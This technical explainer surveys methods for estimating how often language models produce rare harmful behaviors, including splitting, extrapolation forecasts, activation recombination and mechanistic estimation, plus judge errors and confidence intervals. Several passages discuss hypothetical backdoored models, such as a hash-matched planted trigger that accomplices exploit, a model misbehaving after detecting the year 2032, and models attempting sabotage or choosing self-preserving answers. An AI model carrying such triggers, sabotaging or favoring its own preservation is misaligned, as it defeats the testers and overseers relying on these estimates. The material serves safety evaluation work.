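Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the model's most likely next one, the same task that Wu and Hilton studied. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), copies and varies the activations just before the model converts them into logits, rather than the prompts themselves. In the models they tested, each set of these activations is a list of 512 numbers. The method requires access to the model's weights, but each variation requires only the final conversion, not a full run of the model.

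The score is the chosen token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the behavior occurs when this margin reaches zero. The final conversion from activations to logits is close to linear, so the margin should rise fairly steadily toward the activations that produce the token. This makes missing those activations less of a risk than missing the right inputs in a search over text.

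The greater danger is that the activations are unrealistic. Parulekar and Liu collect activations from sampled prompts, transform them to remove the correlations between coordinates, and fit a Student-t distribution to each resulting coordinate. They then estimate a probability under the fitted distribution, which may include activations that no prompt could produce and may assign too little probability to real ones.

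For rare behaviors, the fit matters most in the tails, where there is little data to check it. For example, a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 2,300 times as likely under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom as under a normal distribution with the same variance. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning runs, the normal distribution typically had about five times the loss of the Student-t. Even so, some estimates for prompts made of hexadecimal characters were far too low. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the shape of the fitted distribution, not to slow mixing, so longer chains probably wouldn't help.

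They tested GA-AMLS on the same models and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. On their own error measure, which treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods and Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models. On the two-layer model it tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tends to overestimate and so did better on measures that penalize underestimates more heavily. GA-AMLS had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

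### What each score could miss

The methods differ in which routes their scores are likely to lose:

| Method | What it copies | Access it needs | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Partial responses | Token probabilities | Openings that produced no hits in training |
| Weighted ensembles | Partial responses | Internal activations | Openings that share a bin with many harmless ones |
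| RARETRAP | Numbers that generate prompts | Prompts and responses | Triggers whose close variants get low scores |
| SCARCE | Inputs similar to known failures | Labeled failures and an encoder, such as the judge | Failures unlike the labeled ones |
| GA-AMLS | Final activations | Model weights | Activations that the fitted distribution makes too rare |

Some behaviors may have no intermediate cases that a score could distinguish. Hilton's example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032 could be one. If the model responds to a prompt from 2031 exactly as it does to one from 1999, a score based on its responses gives both the same value. Splitting then has no basis for selecting one prompt over the other, so it finds the behavior no faster than plain sampling.

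## Estimating behaviors that no search has found

Most of the methods described so far estimate a behavior's probability from examples of it. When testers can't find any examples, they can still measure how close ordinary prompts come to causing the behavior and extrapolate, or analyze the network's internals to estimate how often its parts would combine to cause it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

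A prompt that has never led to the behavior still has some probability of producing it, called its elicitation probability, which a tester can compute directly if the behavior is an exact string. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows in a fairly regular way as the set gets larger. They use this pattern to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set than the one they tested.

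Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value is an estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest is an estimate of Q(100). The forecast takes four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share S of queries that score at least as high.
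3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

The line is equivalent to a power law,

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where k is −1/a and c is a constant. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same number.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives 10⁻⁸ for Q(100) and 10⁻⁶ for Q(1,000). With logarithms to base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 8 to 6, so the multiplier is 0.75:

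| n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly have produced no hits, but the riskiest of a million queries is forecast to produce the behavior about three times in a thousand tries. Averaging the fitted curve over all queries gives a p(behavior) of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. About 96% of that comes from queries rarer than one in a thousand, where the curve is entirely extrapolated.

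Small errors in the measurements lead to much larger errors in the forecast. If the highest measured value had been about three times higher or lower, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 2.5 × 10⁻³ or 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, a fiftyfold range. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues say their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

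The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends toward one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of scores above ψ falls off exponentially at the top:

S ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)

Here μ and β set the location and width of the distribution. Taking logarithms gives the line in step 3, with a = −1/β.

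Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape partly by analogy. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar law, though the analogy doesn't prove that the formula holds. The formula implies that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so if no wording of a request ever works more than 10% of the time, the forecast will eventually be too high.

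### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The target behavior was producing a specific sentence that contained dangerous information. They divided the queries into small test sets and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the test sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

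Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were still better than those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The simpler method's forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

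The same line can be used to forecast what fraction of queries exceed a chosen elicitation probability. In the worked extrapolation, about one query in 6.6 million exceeds 1%. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind on the probability that the model would write a key word of the dangerous sentence after the attacker had supplied the words before it. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method.

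They also tested whether system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model, could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On the questions that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the simpler method.

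A red team can use such forecasts to choose between a small model that writes many queries and a larger one that writes fewer for the same cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

These results depend on computing very small elicitation probabilities directly. Jones and colleagues also tried a broader behavior, any response from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained the key word, and measured it by drawing 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. With this method, a query with no hits has a score of minus infinity and can't be one of the ten points on the line. When fewer than ten queries had produced a hit, the researchers drew 500 responses to each query. The forecasts of the highest probability were fairly accurate, with an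 average error of 0.17. But in this form, the method can only forecast how much worse a known problem will get at a larger scale, and can't reveal a problem that has produced no hits.

Angell and colleagues describe the risk measures in this work as hand-crafted proxies, but their own alternative, importance sampling, needs hits too.

### Triggers missing from the test

The line can only extend a trend found in the test queries. In the earlier worked example, a test of 1,000 queries would contain about ten of kind B, each with an elicitation probability of 10⁻³. The ten highest scores would be about equal, so the forecast for a million queries would also be about 10⁻³. But a million queries have a 63% chance of including one of kind C, which elicits the behavior half the time. If the wordings of B had different elicitation probabilities, the line would slope upward, but the slope would depend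 only on those differences.

A test of 1,000 queries has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing C. Without C, the line may fit its ten points perfectly even though the forecast is far too low. The same would happen with the model in Hilton's example, because the ten riskiest queries would reflect ordinary failures, which may be unrelated to what the model does once it detects that the year is 2032.

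The experiments couldn't have exposed this weakness because, for each topic, the same model wrote both the test and deployment queries from the same instructions. Any kind of trigger that it never used was therefore missing from both. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study differences between test and deployment queries, and that real attackers may adapt to the model they are attacking. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because checking them at the scale of a real deployment would require millions or billions of queries.

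They suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive during deployment. This would show when a new kind of trigger starts to raise the highest elicitation probabilities, but only after someone has used it.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Reading the network's internals doesn't require a trend across queries. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, one of the methods that Wu and Hilton tested, estimates how often a random prompt makes a model pick a chosen token. Like GA-AMLS, it works with the final activations, just before the model converts them to logits:

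1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activations for each.
2. *Whiten* the activations, which means transforming them so that all the coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance.
3. Choose a direction that favors the target token. Split each activation into a part a, which lies along that direction, and a part b, which contains everything else.
4. Combine every a with every b to make n² artificial activations.
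5. Count the share of these for which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, but a computer can count the ones that produce the target token without checking each one. The logits are close to linear in the activations, so for any given b, the values of a that give the target token the highest logit form a single range. After sorting the a values once, the computer can quickly count how many fall in each range.

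Suppose the target token wins only if a is unusually large and b is of an unusual kind, and that these conditions are independent and each holds in one prompt in 30,000. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁹. A sample of 65,536 prompts would contain about two suitable values of a and two of b, but almost certainly no prompt with both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about four or five succeed, a proportion close to the true probability.

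Combining the two parts in this way works best if they contribute about equally to the rarity, as Wu and Hilton assume. If any b will do but only one prompt in a billion produces a high enough value of a, the combinations will contain no successes, because they reuse only the values of a already in the sample.

### Why uncorrelated isn't independent

The method also assumes that a and b are independent, so any a could occur with any b. Whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, so neither can be predicted from the other with a linear function. The two conditions would be the same if the activations followed a joint normal distribution, but Parulekar and Liu point out that language models' activations have heavy tails and outliers that can survive whitening.

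Suppose a and b are usually near zero. On one prompt in a thousand, a is +10 or −10, and on a different one in a thousand, b is +10 or −10, with both signs equally likely. The correlation between a and b is zero, but they are never large together. If the target token needs +10 from both, its true probability is zero, but recombination gives an estimate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Recombination can also underestimate the probability. If the two parts always take their large values on the same prompts, but with independent signs, their correlation is still zero. Both parts are then +10 on one prompt in 4,000, but recombination again gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times too low.

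Parulekar and Liu found that in practice the method mainly overestimates rare events. For an audit of catastrophic risks, overestimating is safer than underestimating, though it can raise false alarms. More prompts would reduce the random error but not the bias, which comes from assuming that the parts are independent. Wu and Hilton likewise attribute a plateau in the method's accuracy to dependence between the parts.

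Importance sampling was more accurate overall in the paper's comparison, so the reason to pursue methods like this one is that they might work when no search can find an input that produces the behavior.

### The hash argument

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any piece of data into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, and trying inputs at random would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. But we can easily estimate the probability that a random input has that hash. If each bit of the hash behaves like an independent fair coin flip, the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

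Wu and Hilton use this example to show that estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. An AI model might have a trigger that is just as hard to guess. Importance sampling and splitting would find no hits and estimate the probability as zero, but a method based on an understanding of the mechanism could in principle still give the right probability.

The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example in its essay on tail risk. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and the tester has found a different feature inside the model that causes each one. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The tester can measure how often each feature is active with a few thousand ordinary inputs, without ever seeing a catastrophe.

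Both calculations multiply probabilities as if the events were independent. This is reasonable for SHA-256, because its designers tried to remove every usable pattern and decades of attempts to find one have failed. There are no such reasons to assume independence in a trained network. Suppose one input in a million makes the model attempt sabotage, and attempting sabotage activates all 20 features together. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁶, so the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is far too low in the case the tester is worried about.

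A planted trigger can make even the hash calculation wrong. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave whenever the hash of the prompt matches a stored value. An estimator that treats the stored value as random gives a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. But whoever planted the trigger chose a sentence, computed its hash and stored that. If accomplices later send that sentence as one in every million prompts, the true probability is 10⁻⁶. A tester who accepts any model with an estimated risk below one in a trillion would accept this model.

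The estimator would have to account for the fact that the stored value came from a real sentence that someone intends to use. The Alignment Research Center makes the more general point that if a model contains information that it will meet a certain input, the estimate has to reflect that information.

### Correcting the presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center presumes independence at first and revises the estimate whenever the network's structure gives a reason to. It illustrates this with logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄", and it is true only if every clause is true. If the variables are set at random, a clause with three different variables is true with probability 7/8. For 100 clauses, presuming independence gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is the correct average over randomly generated formulas.

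Now suppose that x₁ appears in 20 of the clauses and never with a "not". All 20 are satisfied whenever x₁ is true, which is the case in half of all settings. Accounting for this raises the estimate sevenfold, to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, even though no one has found a setting that makes the whole formula true.

Computing the exact probability of a behavior is at least NP-hard in general, so most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. The Alignment Research Center hopes only for estimates good enough to detect a model that would cause harm deliberately. It argues that this is possible because training selected the network efficiently, so an equally efficient process could follow the training and record why the network came out as it did. That process would start with an estimate for a random network and revise it as training added structure.

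The simplest way to apply the idea to a network is to go through it one layer at a time, replacing the true distribution of each layer's activations with a simpler approximation. This can fail because the approximation may drop the fact that two values were computed from the same input. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator too simple to capture h treats the answers as two independent coin flips and gives a match a probability of one half. If a network made 30 checks like this with different functions, the estimated probability that they all pass would be about one in a billion, when the true probability is 1.

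Another difficulty is deciding whether to include activations that no input could produce. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network has exactly one trigger among N possible inputs and a 50% chance that it has none. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input triggers it is 1/(2N). But a method that includes only activations that real inputs could produce must give an estimate of zero until it finds the trigger. If the method also includes impossible activations, its estimate can be wrong for a network that checks its own activations for consistency. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests basing estimates on summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, instead of a full distribution of activations.

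When it published the essay, its experiments with this approach hadn't yet beaten importance sampling.

### Estimates for random networks

The clearest success so far came in May 2026, when Wilson Wu, Lecomte, Hilton and colleagues estimated a network's average output without running it on any input (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network whose layers alternate between taking weighted sums and applying a fixed function to each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks in the paper had random weights, and the average was over random inputs from a normal distribution.

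The method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the next neuron computes 2 × ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), its mean is 0.40 and its variance is (4 + 1) × 0.34, or 1.7. Treating it as normal gives a 2.3% chance that it exceeds 3. The true chance is 5.0%, because the distribution has a long upper tail that the mean and variance don't capture. Including third-order cumulants corrects part of this error.

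Estimation is easier for wide networks because each neuron sums many small, nearly independent contributions, and such sums are close to normally distributed. Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of a fixed depth, their best method reaches a given accuracy faster than plain sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU and two other activation functions.

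Cumulant propagation was tested on rare events using networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The last ReLU was replaced with a function that equals 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. The method used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 samples. With the same amount of arithmetic, plain sampling does worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it stayed more accurate than plain sampling and three other methods down to probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

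Even on random networks, the method does poorly when the network is narrow. With eight hidden layers and a width of 256, its most detailed version did worse than plain sampling. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

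The Alignment Research Center has since opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on the algorithms for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### What trained networks would require

The presumption of independence is nearly correct for a random network, but training creates structure that makes it fail. The Alignment Research Center expects that a few higher-order cumulants will matter far more than the rest in trained networks, and that the method will need "advice" about which ones to track. The center plans to update this advice at every step of training. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

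Matching plain sampling by analyzing a network's structure is hard even for tiny trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the organization would consider matching sampling this way a major breakthrough.

The hope that this is possible rests on conjectures. Wu and colleagues conjecture that analyzing a network's structure can match or beat any other way of estimating its behavior, if the estimator also knows how training produced the network. The related computational no-coincidence conjecture is roughly that if a network does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a short explanation that a computer could check. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes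 certain wide random networks as a good setting for this conjecture because their outputs are nearly independent. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanation could be as hard as finding an input that triggers the behavior.

Networks deliberately designed to mislead the estimator are also an open problem. Wu and colleagues think handling them will probably require access to the process that selected the weights. An outside evaluator with full access to the weights but not to that process may therefore lack the information needed to estimate the probability of a planted behavior.

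## Testing whether an estimate can be trusted

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ for a single behavior is nearly impossible to check this way, because seeing the behavior even a few times would take billions of runs. A tester can instead check the estimation method on behaviors common enough to measure by plain sampling, comparing its estimates with the measured rates.

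### Comparing estimates with brute force

The comparison is fair only if the method gets much less computing power than the brute-force measurement and its settings don't depend on the answers. Wu and Hilton chose the temperatures of their importance-sampling methods using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, then tested them on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A tester could do the same for a real behavior, since plain sampling can measure rates in the more common range.

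The brute-force measurements have errors too. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per request, which give a relative error of about 10% for a rate of 1% and about 32% for a rate of 10⁻³. Parulekar and Liu calculate that the brute-force measurements in Wu and Hilton's test have an error of about 50% at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. Some of the rarest tokens in that test also appeared more often than their true probabilities predict, by chance, so an accurate method will seem to underestimate them.

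If a method reports 95% intervals, about 95 in every 100 of them should contain the true rate.

### Scoring rules for rare probabilities

To compare methods, a tester has to combine each method's errors on many behaviors into one score. Squared error doesn't work for tiny probabilities. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ for a true probability of 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times too high, but it has almost the same squared error as an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a true probability of 10⁻⁵, which is only 10% too high.

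Squaring the difference between the logarithms fixes this but rewards dishonest answers. Suppose a tester thinks that a probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. The average, which determines the expected number of incidents, is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. But an answer of 10⁻⁶, fifty times smaller, gets the lowest expected squared log error. A scoring rule is *proper* if the honest average gets the best expected score, so squared log error is not proper.

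Wu and Hilton used a proper rule, the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q is now the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio p/q, so the same relative error gives the same loss for common and rare behaviors. A tenfold underestimate (p/q = 10) gives a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while a tenfold overestimate (p/q = 0.1) gives 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4.

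Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses for zero estimates by fitting a curve that replaces each estimate x with axᶜ + b, which turns a zero into b. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss, and scored each token with a curve fitted to the others. This fit requires the true probabilities, and it also hides consistent errors. If a method's estimates are always 100 times too high, a suitable value of a removes the error completely. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a method separates rarer tokens from more common ones, which is useful but different from calibration.

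The *Shifted-Power Bregman* (SPB) loss, which Parulekar and Liu published in July 2026, needs no such fit:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q

The integral adds up a cost along the way from the true probability to the estimate. Each step costs more near zero, so underestimates can cost more than overestimates, and α controls how much more. The small number ε keeps the cost of a zero estimate finite. Here are the losses when ε is negligible:

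| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 | 4,900 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. An optional factor gives rarer behaviors more weight.

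### How the ranking reverses

Which method has the lowest average loss depends on α. The table shows average losses on Wu and Hilton's test, without the fitted curve. MHIS and ITGIS are the two importance-sampling methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) recombines activations, and GA-AMLS is Parulekar and Liu's splitting method. The last row is an uninformative baseline that always gives a probability of 100%.

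| Method | One layer, α = 1.5 | One layer, α = 2 | Four layers, α = 1.5 | Four layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 312,000 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 83,800 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 7.9 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 670 | 28 | 4,547 |
| Always 100% | over 600 | 10 to 20 | over 600 | 10 to 20 |

GA-AMLS scores better when underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally, and QLD scores better when underestimates are penalized more. On seven of the eight input distributions for the one-layer model, QLD's loss at α = 2 was between 3.8 and 6.2. A method would get losses in this range if its estimates were always between about 120 and 1,300 times too high.

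At α = 2, the useless program scores better than all four methods on the four-layer model and all but QLD on the one-layer model, because a few severe underestimates dominate the methods' averages. At α = 3, its loss is never more than 0.5, so it would score better than a method that is perfect except for one tenfold underestimate in every fifty estimates. A high α may reflect how much harm a catastrophe would do, but a tester who uses one should include a trivial program like this in the comparison.

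Both importance-sampling methods do far worse here than in Wu and Hilton's ranking, where they beat QLD. Removing the fitted curve exposed their zero estimates, and Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the QLD code that had made QLD look worse. The exact size of the importance-sampling losses means little because it depends on ε. With the ε used for α = 2, a zero estimate gives a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. GA-AMLS still did best at α = 1.5 on the one-layer and four-layer models over a wide range of ε.

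### From easier cases to rarer ones

A method that works on common behaviors may fail on rare ones. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the four-layer model, QLD had an average loss of 9.9 at α = 1.5, against 30.7 for GA-AMLS. For tokens between about 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹, QLD's loss was 95.3, against 18.6 for GA-AMLS. A tester who could check only the more common tokens would have chosen the worse method for the rare ones.

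It therefore helps to plot the ratio of estimate to truth against the true probability. If the errors stay about the same size from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, it is reasonable to expect similar errors at 10⁻⁷. If they grow steadily, they will probably keep growing. Neither pattern helps much in predicting the errors for a rare behavior with a different cause. For example, accurate estimates of how often a model swears are weak evidence that the same method can estimate how often it commits sabotage. It is better to test the method on milder versions of the same behavior, or on the same behavior in a model with less safety training, where it is common enough to count.

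### False hits

All of this assumes the judge labels transcripts correctly. At the worked example's true rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, a million transcripts contain 11 or 12 real cases. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand, it adds about 1,000 false hits. The measured rate is about 10⁻³, which is 88 times too high, and only about 1% of the hits are real.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violence, gives the general rule. When 1% of cases are real, half of a tool's flags are correct only if the tool is 99 times as likely to flag a real case as it is to flag one that isn't. When the share of real cases is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, it would have to be about 87,000 times as likely.

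In principle, a tester can subtract the false hits. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from medical screening:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here f is the judge's false-positive rate and s is its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it catches. Both are estimated from transcripts that people have labeled. The correction works well at ordinary rates. In one of their examples, about 200 labeled transcripts are enough to give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

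For a rare behavior, the correction needs an impractically accurate estimate of f. In the example above, overestimating f by just 1% would lower the corrected rate from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and overestimating it by 2% would make the rate negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula implies that reducing the error from f to 10% of the true rate would take about 760 million labeled harmless transcripts.

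Re-checking the hits is much easier, because people can read a thousand flagged transcripts and discard the false ones. A second judge can shorten the list first. If it also has a false-positive rate of one in a thousand and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about one false hit will remain. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so a person should still read the remaining transcripts.

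Importance sampling doesn't correct for the judge's false positives, because it estimates how often the judge would flag ordinary transcripts, rightly or wrongly. A single false positive on an ordinary transcript can also have a huge weight, so reviewers should start with the flagged transcripts with the largest weights.

### Missed cases

Correcting for missed cases is harder because they are hidden among the unflagged transcripts. If the judge catches 80% of real cases, it flags about nine of the 11 or 12 and misses two or three, which are left among 999,000 unflagged transcripts. Someone who reads a thousand of those transcripts at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding a missed case.

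A larger random sample can still mislead. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) considers a sample that should contain one error on average. It has a 37% chance of containing no errors and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which would make the estimated number of errors at least double the true number. The paper proposes sampling likely errors more often and reweighting them, as in importance sampling. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) does this in batches, using the labels so far to choose what people should label next. If a judge gives graded scores, its likely misses are the transcripts just below the cutoff. Checking those transcripts won't find misbehavior that the judge scores as completely harmless, so it also helps to run the judge on real cases found by other people or methods.

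A tester who lacks a good estimate of the judge's sensitivity can report the rate of confirmed hits as a minimum. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) does this for a judge that missed many cases but produced at most three false positives in 200 checks. The paper says its measured rate of 10.91% should be read as "at least 10.91%". This is sound when the measured rate is about 11%, but the same check would be useless for the worked example. Even zero false positives in 200 checks could not rule out a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which is about 1,300 times the true rate of the behavior.

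A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their correction stays valid for new data if the judge's answer depends only on whether a response is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests whether this condition holds when one judge grades two models. It measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of negative cases that the judge labels correctly. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 when judging one model and 0.53 when judging the other. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

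Error rates also change during a search on a single model, as happened with the first-aid advice about ice in WeirdChat, so people have to measure them on transcripts from that search.

### Intervals for sampling error

Once people have confirmed the hits, a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be because of chance in sampling. For k hits in n independent plain samples, the *Clopper–Pearson* interval runs from the lowest to the highest rate compatible with the result. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

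The *Wilson* interval is a simpler approximation:

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

It is usually a little narrower, but its coverage is sometimes slightly below 95%.

Neither formula suits importance sampling, where hits have different weights. The bootstrap, which Dorman and colleagues used for their chains, works for importance sampling if the tester keeps messages from the same conversation together when resampling. If the estimate includes a correction for judge errors, Fiedler resamples the labeled set separately so that the interval also includes the uncertainty from that set.

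These are the results for a million plain samples:

| Interval | 11 hits | No hits |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wilson | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bootstrap | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 to 0 |

With no hits, the bootstrap interval is worthless, because redrawing a sample without hits never produces one. (The Clopper–Pearson limit is higher than the 3/n from the rule for zero hits because it allows 2.5% for error on each side instead of 5% on one.)

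### Errors that no interval shows

An interval can be narrow and still be far from the true rate. In the worked example, a sampler that covers only the odd string C gives an interval of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the true rate is 23 times higher. Simulating a user who makes only everyday requests gives a rate about 11 times too low, and using the judge with a thousand false hits gives one 88 times too high. More samples would narrow all three intervals around the wrong values.

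Repeating the whole procedure doesn't reveal these errors either. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. The runs typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less, but the standard deviation of the estimates' errors ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of about 1,300, depending on the model and the input distribution. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance of the errors.

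Errors on known cases give a more realistic range. If a method's errors on comparable behaviors have a standard deviation of a factor of 5, two standard deviations are a factor of 25, so an estimate of 10⁻⁸ has a range of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A tester can also recompute the estimate with other reasonable input distributions and judges, and report how much it changes.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

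Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show how to prove a lower bound on the probability of a behavior for a single prompt. They treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Different branches can't both occur, so the total probability of the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true probability of harm.

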